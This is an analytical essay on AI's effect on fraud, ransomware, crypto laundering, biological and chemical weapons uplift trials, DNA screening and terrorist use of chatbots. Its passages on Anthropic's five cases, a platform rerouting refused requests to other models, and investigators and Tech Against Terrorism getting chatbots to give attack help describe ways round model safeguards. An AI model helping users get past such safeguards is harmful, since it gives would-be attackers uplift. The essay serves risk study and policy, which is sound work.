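The break-even arithmetic for scams also applies to forged applications for bank accounts. If one application in 100 succeeds and each takes $20 of labour, an account costs the thief $2,000. If AI cuts the cost of an application to $0.20, the account costs $20. Banks can respond by linking applications that come from the same device or reuse the same face. They can also restrict what a new account may do, which works even against a perfect forgery. American rules have long let banks delay access to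 money paid into accounts less than 30 days old.

AI may help more with recruiting real people. Persuading someone to take a false job requires the same kind of conversation that models already hold in romance scams, and the recruit has a real identity that passes every check. A model could also keep track of hundreds of mules at once, but it can't easily make a bank trust them. Florêncio and Herley compare an irreversible transfer to a loan, because the bank loses money if the customer cannot repay it. Most mules are poor, so a cautious bank will limit how much each one can send. The two papers appeared long before today's models, so they show where AI could relieve a shortage but not that it has done so.

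Fraudsters can get money more easily when they persuade victims to send it themselves. The American refund rule covers unauthorised transfers, so it generally doesn't protect someone who willingly pays a romance scammer or a fake investment site. A model that deceives people well therefore also helps criminals cash out.

Intruders can also make an organisation's own payment system send them money. *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a warning from CERT-In, India's computer emergency agency. Attackers using AI changed business records or approval arrangements, and legitimate systems then paid out without raising an alarm. In a related campaign, AI agents cut the time between break-in and final damage from days to a few hours. The agency did not disclose how much the attackers took. The attackers did not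 have to sell stolen data or bargain with anyone, but they still needed accounts to receive the payments and a way to move the money before the victim noticed.

### More ransomware, but no more revenue

An extortionist faces a different problem, because the victim has to choose to pay. Cong, Harvey and colleagues (2025) studied negotiations between attackers and victims and found that ransomware gangs operate like firms and carefully manage their reputations. AI can bargain with many victims at once in their own languages, but it is less able to convince them that the gang will keep its word.

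Victims have good reason to doubt that paying will help. Coveware, a company that advises victims of extortion, believes that paying to stop criminals from spreading stolen data achieves almost nothing, according to SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining*. Victims who pay to unlock their files may get them back, but not if the attacker has lost the key, as in the JadePuffer attack.

Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* and TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* report Chainalysis's estimates of how often ransomware victims pay. TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* reports Coveware's figures, which come from its own cases.

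| | Chainalysis, 2025 | Coveware, July to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Victims who paid | 28.8% | 23% (19% if the attacker only stole data) |
| Median payment | $59,556 | $140,000 |
| Average payment | – | $376,941 |
| Total paid | About $820 million | – |

The share of victims who pay has since fallen further, reaching a new record low in April to June 2026, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). A few large payments distorted the average amount paid in that period.

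Gangs claimed 50% more victims in 2025 than in 2024, but Chainalysis's estimate of total payments fell by about 8%, so revenue per claimed attack fell by almost 40%. Total payments fell even though the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556. The true fall in revenue per attack may be smaller, because gangs sometimes invent victims and analysts often discover further payments later.

These figures can't isolate the effect of AI. TechRadar also reports 85 active extortion groups, many more than in earlier years, and police action against the gangs' servers and launderers. The surge in AI-assisted intrusions that British officials reported came only in autumn 2026, and there is no full-year total for 2026 yet.

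Low payment rates may not discourage attackers whose costs are falling. In Coveware's 2025 figures, attackers collected an average of about $87,000 per victim, including the 77% of victims who paid nothing. If only 5% of victims had paid, and the average payment had been the same, attackers would still have collected about $19,000 per victim. That would be a good return on an intrusion that costs a few hundred dollars, though a poor one on weeks of skilled work.

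Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes gangs that attack medium-sized companies in large numbers, demand smaller ransoms and get paid more often than average, while other groups spend heavily on breaking into a few large firms. If AI favours attacking many medium-sized companies, the damage could rise even while criminal revenue stays flat, because a company that refuses to pay still has to repair its systems.

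### Laundering the Bybit theft

The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, shows how much a well-organised group can move. On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea five days later. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that by 4 March the thieves had converted 83% of the ether into bitcoin and spread it over almost 7,000 wallets, the addresses that hold cryptocurrency.

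On 21 April Zhou published another count, which valued the stolen funds at $1.4 billion.

| Status of the funds | Share | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Still traceable | 68.6% | $960 million |
| No longer traceable | 27.6% | $386 million |
| Frozen | 3.8% | $54 million |

Stolen cryptocurrency is much easier to trace than to recover. Anyone can follow a payment on the public ledger, but only a company that holds the funds or controls the currency can freeze them. Investigators had lost track of about seven dollars for every dollar frozen. The thieves could also wait, because North Korea was not going to arrest them.

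There is no public evidence that the launderers depended on general-purpose AI, and ordinary software can split and forward payments. AI could help a less experienced group plan its transfers and react quickly when an exchange blocks one. But it would not supply the brokers who exchange cryptocurrency for cash, and North Korea spent years building up that part of its network.

Investigators were short of labour too. Bybit offered a reward to anyone who helped freeze the money and received 5,443 reports in two months, of which only 70 were valid. AI could speed up the sorting of such reports.

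### Slowing the money down

Tracing works better against some criminals than others. *A Tale of Two Markets* (2023) followed 13,497 ransom payments, worth more than $101 million, to 87 criminal actors. The actors differed greatly in how quickly they laundered the money and how they used exchanges, and the paper concluded that professional gangs that rent out their ransomware are especially hard to defend against. Cong and colleagues think that blanket restrictions on cryptocurrency might be counterproductive.

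Banks see payments before the money has gone, and their own AI can help them decide which ones to question. Most transfers are honest, so false alarms matter as much as missed thefts. Suppose one transfer in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a system catches 90% of the frauds while wrongly flagging 0.1% of honest transfers. In a million transfers, it would catch 90 frauds and flag about 1,000 honest transfers. If better software cut the false alarm rate to 0.01%, it would flag only about 100 honest transfers, and the bank could telephone every customer whose transfer was flagged. Criminals can use AI to make transfers look ordinary, but the simplest way is to send less money more slowly, which reduces their income.

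Florêncio and Herley argued that banks gain more from detecting suspicious transfers than from strengthening logins. They suggested that a mule's bank contact the banks that had recently sent the mule money, so that victims would learn of the theft within days instead of weeks. AI could handle these routine enquiries in large numbers if the banks are willing to share the information.

A delay gives people time to make these checks. Since October 2024 British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. An attacker who uses AI to break in within hours still has to wait for the money if the bank holds the payment. Delays also inconvenience honest customers, and they do little for a victim who still believes the scammer when the bank calls.

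That month Britain also began requiring banks to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, so a bank that holds mules' accounts now pays for part of the fraud that passes through them and has a stronger reason to find and close those accounts.

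## Biological and chemical weapons: knowledge, laboratory skill and materials

Someone who wants to kill people with a germ or a poison has to make it, keep it usable and spread it, and AI helps least with this physical work. A thief who uses AI, by contrast, can do nearly all the work on a computer. Scientific literature relevant to biological and chemical weapons has been in libraries for decades, but few groups have tried to make these weapons and fewer have succeeded. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the Soviet state both struggled despite having plenty of written knowledge.

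### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war. It had thousands of followers, some of them science graduates, and a lot of money. As a registered religion, it attracted little police attention. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo for a 2011 study of the cult's weapons work. They concluded that the biological programme failed, while the chemical programme was more capable than even the 1995 Tokyo subway attack suggests. Members tried several times in the early 1990s to spread bacteria or toxins, with no known victims. At least one of the strains they used was a harmless vaccine strain.

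The cult's chemists had an easier task than its biologists, because chemical reactions are simpler to check and repeat than processes that use living organisms. Accidents still injured cult members, and the large production plant never worked as intended. After a newspaper reported chemical traces near the cult's buildings in January 1995, the leaders had their stock destroyed. Members then hurriedly made the batch used in the subway attack. It was impure and they spread it crudely, which probably saved many lives.

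Danzig and colleagues compare the danger from such groups to Russian roulette. Most will fail, but nobody can tell in advance which one won't.

### Why the Soviet programme needed people as well as documents

The Soviet Union, unlike Aum, employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons and could supply whatever they needed. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even this programme depended on skills nobody had managed to write down. When a plant in Kazakhstan received the instructions for a weapon that military scientists had already developed, it still needed some of those scientists to come and help, and then spent years making adjustments.

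She describes tacit knowledge as held by teams as well as individuals. A group that has worked together for years knows whose measurements to trust and what to try when a batch fails. Secrecy damages this knowledge because people who aren't allowed to discuss their work can't correct one another. Both Aum and the Soviet programme restricted who could know what.

Secrecy also helped the Soviet leadership, because a state that hides a programme's purpose can get useful work from people who might refuse to build a weapon. Anthropic cites the account of Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet weapons scientist who defected in 1992. He said that most of the programme's thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science, and that some learned its purpose only after promotion to an inner circle.

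| Requirement | Aum Shinrikyo | Soviet programme | What a general-purpose model could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written knowledge | Available | Available | A great deal, quickly |
| Tacit knowledge | Adequate in chemistry, poor in biology | Built up over decades | Advice on what went wrong, but no practice |
| Teamwork | A small, secretive circle | Large teams that secrecy divided | Some specialist advice without another accomplice |
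| Materials | Money to buy them | Supplied by the state | Help with searching and paperwork |
| Dissemination | Crude | Years of testing | Advice that the attacker would still have to test |

Failure at any of these steps can end the attempt, so a study of AI's effect on one step only partly shows how AI changes the chance of success.

### The first planning trials

In the first controlled studies, people planned attacks on paper. In RAND's exercise, published in 2024, 15 teams played terrorists planning a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts graded the plans and found no significant difference between the two groups in how workable they were. The models dated from the summer of 2023. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) also asks whether the same teams might later have chosen a deadlier weapon, which can't be learned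 from a short exercise.

OpenAI's trial, also from 2024, compared using GPT-4 with having internet access alone among 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 students. With the model, accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but both gains could have been due to chance. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes the effect as mild at most. Both 2024 studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are so old.

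### Written tests

By 2025 AI models were outscoring virologists on difficult questions in their field. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to solve practical problems in virus research, often with a photograph of the result. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. The model answered about 44% of the questions correctly, compared with an average of 22% for the virologists.

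A test like this measures the model alone, but *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured what novices could do with a model. The researchers gave people eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with AI also beat specialists on three of the four sets for which the researchers had specialists' scores.

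The models often did better alone than when novices used them. The novices failed to ask for, or to accept, the best answers available. As users become more skilled, the measured uplift could rise even if the models stay the same.

### Larger trials of attack planning

In 2025 Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25% of the marks, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. In a trial earlier that year with a weaker model, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail, so high marks don't mean that a plan would work. Both trials were also small. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices.

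Amazon ran a much larger study, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The study collected plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks from 527 non-experts. Participants in the biological and chemical groups had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. Each participant played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties.

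Some participants planned with only a search engine, and others had an unreleased model from the start. Another group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, spanned at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared in both the plans written from scratch and the revised ones.

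| | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | 19% | 69% |
| Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | 7% | 11% |
| Estimated chance of mass casualties | 2.6% | 11% |
| Material uplift over a search engine | No | No |

The model gave participants expert-level instruction, but their plans were not materially better than those of people with a search engine. The search engine may have found equivalent information, or the participants may have been unable to use the model's instruction. The study did find material uplift for radiological weapons, so its method could detect an effect.

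The requirement was strict, though, since a model that greatly improved only new plans or only revised plans would not have met it. In chemistry, the model improved the practical side of revised plans but not their science. The chances in the table are also experts' guesses about attacks that nobody carried out.

Some later tests compare one model with another. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the AI company Reflection in November 2026, describes a planning trial with 20 novices. Ten used Reflection's new model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The result gives no sign that Beam would add to the danger from a model people already had, but the trial was far too small to rule that out. It also had no internet-only group, so it can't measure how much either model helped.

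People with scientific training may benefit more from AI than novices. In a 2026 Anthropic trial, biologists with doctorates were scored on planning a biological catastrophe. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with the company's model and 0.37 without it, although no plan was fully workable. If AI raised everyone's chance of success by 40%, a novice with a 0.1% chance would then have a 0.14% chance, and a specialist with a 5% chance would have a 7% chance. Each specialist would add 50 times as much risk as each novice, though there are far fewer specialists.

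### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit research group, tested whether AI helps people do the physical work. Its study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The developers' biological filters were off.

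The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff taught them safety but not technique. Participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked.

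| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Kept cells alive through three rounds of growth | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no detectable difference on the main measure, but it did help people get further. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and succeeded with the cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would raise success at a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the one they had registered in advance.

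Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few for a precise answer. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% is the true rate without AI, the rate with AI could plausibly be from 1.6% to 17%. The trial was large enough to distinguish between the success rates its planners had expected, about 19% and 40%. At the rates actually observed, a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

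Someone who completed all three tasks in the trial would still have been a long way from having a weapon. Active Site supplied the building, equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through from start to finish. They did not have to produce a dangerous organism in quantity or spread it.

Hong and colleagues found few earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work, and all were small, short or both. One of these, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, compared how well ten employees of an American national laboratory did a harmless task, five with ChatGPT and five without. The AI users did somewhat better, but with groups this small the difference could easily have been due to chance.

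### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Many readers took the Active Site result as evidence that the need for tacit knowledge still protects the public. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They work with SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, and did the analysis with RAND.

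A later analysis looked at DNA assembly, which begins with choosing materials, a step that can be done entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original study counted 56 of those requests as correct. But many people had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. By their last attempt, only 29 people were using both the right pieces and a method that could work, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

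The success rate in the laboratory was 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count. The models had often given wrong advice about the choice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make those mistakes and answer badly worded questions better.

If all 60 people had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished this task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly despite bad advice may also have been the most skilled at lab work. Even if twice as many had finished, they would still have faced the virus production task, which was also hard. But some of the failures that looked like a lack of manual skill came from an error that newer software can correct.

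Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills, so security policy shouldn't rely on inexperience to prevent it. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio. The trial gives them some support. Its designers had expected that keeping cells alive would be hard, because students usually learn it from a teacher, but more than half of the internet group managed it.

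But Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence concerns teams that had to produce a weapon reliably and in quantity, while Jia and colleagues discuss the minimum a single attacker would need. Both can be right, because a lack of tacit knowledge may do little to stop someone from growing a dangerous germ but still make it very hard to turn that germ into a weapon that kills thousands, unless it spreads from person to person.

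### Why high scores and small effects can coexist

Wrong advice only partly explains why a model that outscores virologists on tests helped beginners so little. Experts write the test questions and know which details matter, but a novice may leave out the observation that would explain a failure, or may not recognise a wrong answer. Active Site's participants sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph, and people who used the models more did no better with the cells.

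Some skills are also easier to show than to describe. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Test questions also use cleaner data than ordinary laboratory work, which produces blurred images and results that contradict each other. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 routine tasks because existing tests relied on charts and images that scientists had selected for publication.

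Laboratory work also requires deciding what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the scientists had made a decision, then asked for the next step. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well, and a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An expert can supply that hint but a novice usually can't, so the same model may be more useful to an expert.

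These obstacles may all be temporary. Developers can train models to ask for a photograph or to choose experiments better, and users are learning too. The trial is good evidence about what beginners could do with AI in the summer of 2025, but weaker evidence about the end of 2026.

### What developers conclude about their newest models

Developers now judge the risk higher than the trial alone would suggest. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon.

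This is a judgement about capability, and nobody has shown that a beginner can complete the work. Anthropic has reason to be cautious, since underestimating the danger would do far more harm than overestimating it. The public version of its November model has extra biological safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and biomedical organisations can apply for fuller access. Laboratory trials with newer models would test the company's judgement more directly. Reflection says its own trials are at an early stage.

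### Five cases among working scientists

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. It believed no private company had published such evidence before. The users were working scientists who had evaded the company's ban on access from their countries. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

| Research | What Claude did |
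|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more dangerous | Filters blocked the grant application; Claude later edited related research documents |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped to plan experiments, analyse data and edit text |
| How pox viruses disable the immune system | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| A catalogue of venom molecules, mainly for new painkillers | Helped to build it, along with software that designs new variants |
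| Redesigned toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and with progress reports that kept the toxins' identities vague |

The bird flu project was probably the most dangerous, because a version that spread easily between people could cause a pandemic. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models had confined the work to its weakest ones, and the company judged that these gave mainly clerical help and limited uplift.

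The grant application on the mosquito-borne virus described work by civilian researchers at a military institute. It came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists and hid their locations. After Claude refused their requests, the platform's developers began sending such requests to other companies' models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days.

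The other three projects mostly got past the filters. The pox virus study aimed to weaken the virus, and the venom research could lead to useful medicines. But the same results could help someone strengthen the virus or use venom to cause harm. Filters can't reliably distinguish these purposes, which is one reason to check who the user is.

In a wider search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says that the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. The cases do show that the people most likely to benefit from a capable model are those who already have a laboratory, colleagues and legal access to materials. They face few of the obstacles that a terrorist usually would, and a government that wanted a weapon could use their work without telling them.

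### Screening orders for DNA

Most laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. If they find a match, they can ask for an explanation or refuse the order. This screening matters more as AI improves, because a person with perfect instructions still needs the material.

But a checkpoint works only if people can't go round it. In the spam trade, blocking a few banks was promising because spammers took weeks to replace them. If companies with 80% of the DNA market screened their orders, they would stop fewer than 80% of attackers, because a determined attacker would look for a company that didn't screen. Many biosecurity specialists therefore want the law to require every seller to screen orders.

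Rules on DNA screening are still patchy. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. The United States has relied on conditions attached to research money, which don't bind private buyers who have no federal funding. A 2024 federal framework told grant holders to buy only from companies that screen, but an executive order in May 2025 called for a revised version within 90 days. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. In September 2026, *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) still found gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules for risky research.

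AI also makes screening harder. The software flags sequences that resemble known threats, and a newly designed sequence may resemble none of them. Microsoft researchers reported such a weakness in 2025 and helped repair most of it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites tests in which AI agents beat the typical human expert at tasks that included evading screening. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that this kind of research is moving faster than its regulation. A better system would also predict what a sequence does, and AI could help build it.

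Customer checks don't depend on recognising the sequence, so they still help when the screening software misses a dangerous one. They are weakest against someone with a legitimate job, such as the scientists in Anthropic's cases, and they can't stop a state that makes its own DNA.

Chemical weapons need different controls from biological ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists chemicals that governments must declare and allows international inspectors to visit chemical plants. Aum bought its ingredients before those controls took effect. AI may weaken controls that depend on lists by proposing unlisted poisons. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that researchers who ran drug-discovery software in reverse generated designs for 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. A chemist would still have had to find a way to make each one. The article also reports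 that many scientists think existing defences are sufficient.

### Can machines replace laboratory skill?

If robots could do the laboratory work, a person would no longer need the manual skill to do it. In an automated laboratory, machines measure and mix liquids, grow cells and record the results. Some of these laboratories accept instructions from customers over the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* identifies AI control of such laboratories as a concern, and reports that AI agents outperformed the typical expert on test tasks in laboratory automation.

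Much of this is already practical for legitimate research. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a commercial automated laboratory, which ran tens of thousands of reactions to lower the cost of making proteins. In a separate experiment, OpenAI had the model improve a standard procedure for joining pieces of DNA, which takes place in one tube at one temperature. The model's changes made it 79 times as efficient. Such a simple procedure suits this kind of test because, as OpenAI explains, its ingredients are known and its result is easy to measure, whereas growing living cells is much less predictable.

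Automation removes some of the need for tacit knowledge, but people still have to load materials, maintain the machines and deal with unexpected failures. A customer who uses someone else's laboratory also gives up secrecy, because the operator knows who is paying, what the machines did and which materials arrived. The operator can also refuse suspicious work. Remote laboratories could become a checkpoint, like DNA synthesis companies, if their operators check customers and experiments carefully.

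That protection disappears when the attacker owns the machines. These machines are expensive and need technicians, so for now they would help a state or a well-funded company far more than a lone attacker. Cheap machines that work without experts would help a lone attacker more, because they would supply practised skill and let the attacker work in private. The attacker would still need materials and a way to spread the result.

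### What forecasters expect

Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI-assisted biological catastrophe from past cases, because there haven't been any. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people tend to judge future dangers only by what has already happened and recommend combining detailed scenarios with independent estimates of how likely each one is.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 people with strong forecasting records. Before anyone knew the result of the Active Site trial, the typical respondent expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%. Experts may underestimate how much lab work depends on tacit knowledge because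 they use it without noticing.

Survey respondents also estimated the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, meaning one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The last two rows below describe hypothetical results from repeating the trial with newer models.

| What respondents knew or imagined | Median chance of a major outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Before the trial result | 0.3% |
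| After the trial result | 0.2% |
| If 25% of the AI group succeeded, against 5% without AI | 0.7% |
| If 50% of the AI group succeeded | 1.3% |

The estimates include accidental releases, so they are not forecasts of misuse alone. Respondents also disagreed widely in the first round, when a quarter put the chance at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed after they saw the trial result and one another's answers.

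Even a rise in the yearly risk from 0.3% to 0.7% would add $4 billion a year in expected damage if each outbreak cost $1 trillion. That could justify considerable spending on DNA screening and vaccines. In an earlier survey by the same institute, published in 2025, the median expert thought the yearly risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% once a model matched a leading team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. With compulsory DNA screening and stronger safeguards on models, they expected it to fall back to about 0.4%.

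Most of those experts had thought that no model would reach that score before 2030, but one had already done so by the time the survey came out. The later group made their forecasts after that, yet still started from 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different participants and different definitions of the disaster, but it suggests that forecasters give less weight to a test score once a model has achieved it. After the trial, the later group expected only 7% of AI-assisted participants to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030.

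## Why terrorist attacks are rare, and what AI adds to planning and recruitment

Many terrorist attacks need no specialist equipment. Almost any adult can get a knife or a car and find a crowded place, yet hardly anyone carries out an attack. Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's annual review, lists 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025, including those that failed or were stopped by police. That is about one for every ten million inhabitants. Most of the attackers acted alone or in small cells. Lone attackers carried out 93% of fatal attacks in the West, according to a Global Terrorism Index report covered by Fox News (2025).

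Terrorism is much more common where a state is weak or at war. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts the deaths from the conflict with Boko Haram, a jihadist movement based in Nigeria, at about 43,000. The rarity of attacks therefore needs explaining mainly in peaceful countries, where the means of attack are just as available.

### Why so few people attack

Very few people want to kill strangers, even among committed extremists. Kempkey and colleagues cite a study that found that at most one in nine Western jihadists who had gone to fight abroad came back to join a plot at home.

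Indiscriminate killing can also turn people against an organised group that lives among them and depends on them for recruits and money. A lone attacker has no such supporters to lose, and an apocalyptic cult like Aum Shinrikyo may not care about losing them.

Terrorists who do attempt attacks often fail. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* attributes many failures to stress, inexperience and poor organisation. Lack of information seems to matter less. Bomb-making manuals have circulated freely for decades, but Kempkey and colleagues point out that no surge in sophisticated attacks followed.

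Accomplices can supply what one person lacks, but any of them may go to the police. In 2015 a French far-right extremist who was planning 15 attacks tried to buy weapons from a Ukrainian serviceman. The serviceman told Ukraine's security service, which let the sale go ahead and arrested the buyer at the border. If each accomplice has a 10% chance of giving a plot away, a plot with five accomplices has a 59% chance of staying secret, and a plot with ten has a 35% chance.

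Finally, most groups copy what has worked before. A new kind of bomb that fails to explode wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group, and testing it attracts attention. Guns and a few types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of attacks in the past decade, according to CSIS.

| What limits attacks | What AI could change |
|---|---|
| Few people want to kill | Little, though a chatbot may encourage someone already inclined to violence |
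| Supporters would object | Almost nothing |
| Attackers are often incompetent | Better plans, but not steadier nerves or more practice |
| Accomplices may inform | Less need for human advisers, but not for people who supply materials |
| Groups prefer proven methods | Familiar methods become easier to learn |

### Advice without an accomplice

An experienced adviser can answer an attack planner's questions and help when something goes wrong, which a manual can't do, but every conversation with the adviser may expose the plot. Kempkey and colleagues argue that a chatbot offers some of the adviser's flexibility while letting the planner work alone.

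Developers train their models to refuse such requests, with mixed results. Tech Against Terrorism, a monitoring group that the UN's counter-terrorism directorate supports, sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases to 27 models. The German broadcaster DW reports that 32% of the requests produced usable information, and ASIS International gives a refusal rate of 57%. If each attempt had an independent 32% chance of success, someone who tried three models would have a 69% chance of getting usable information. The true figure is probably lower, because a request that one model refuses is more likely to fail with the next.

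*US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, November 2026) reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help planning attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. These tests show that safeguards often fail, but they do not measure how much the answers would help an attacker.

### What attackers asked chatbots

On 1 January 2025 a highly decorated American soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas and killed himself. Seven people had minor injuries and the building was barely damaged. Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025) reports that police found he had used the chatbot to plan the attack. He asked it about explosives, ammunition and fireworks. The sheriff called this a "game changer", while OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had only given him information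 that was already public, according to The Decoder. A search engine would probably have been just as useful to him.

Lists of AI-assisted attacks often include the one in New Orleans on the same day, in which a man killed 14 people with a truck. His best-known use of such technology was to scout the area with smart glasses, as Broekaert and Clarke describe, but an ordinary camera could have done much the same.

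In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. US investigators found that he had asked an AI chat program about explosives. The chatbot may have saved him time, but this kind of information was available long before chatbots. The chatbot also didn't replace human help. Prosecutors accused a second man of supplying chemicals and joining in experiments at the bomber's home.

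The New Delhi case involved an organised cell. A car exploded near the city's Red Fort in November 2025, killing more than ten people. Indian investigators filed charges in May 2026. According to CSIS, the charges describe how the main suspect, who had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, used YouTube as well as ChatGPT to learn about making an improvised rocket. The cell used a car bomb instead, so this research may not have contributed to the deaths.

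Some of the other cases are school or campus shootings, which count as terrorism only if the attacker had a political or religious aim. OECD's *ChatGPT Used to Plan and Execute Florida State University Shooting* (2026) describes an attack in April 2025 that killed two people. The accused student had asked ChatGPT about weapons and about how many victims it takes to attract media attention. The student could have found the second answer in news archives, though less directly. In February 2026 an 18-year-old who had used ChatGPT killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. ASIS International reports that a victim's family claims in a lawsuit that the chatbot gave "information, guidance, and assistance", but no court has tested that claim yet.

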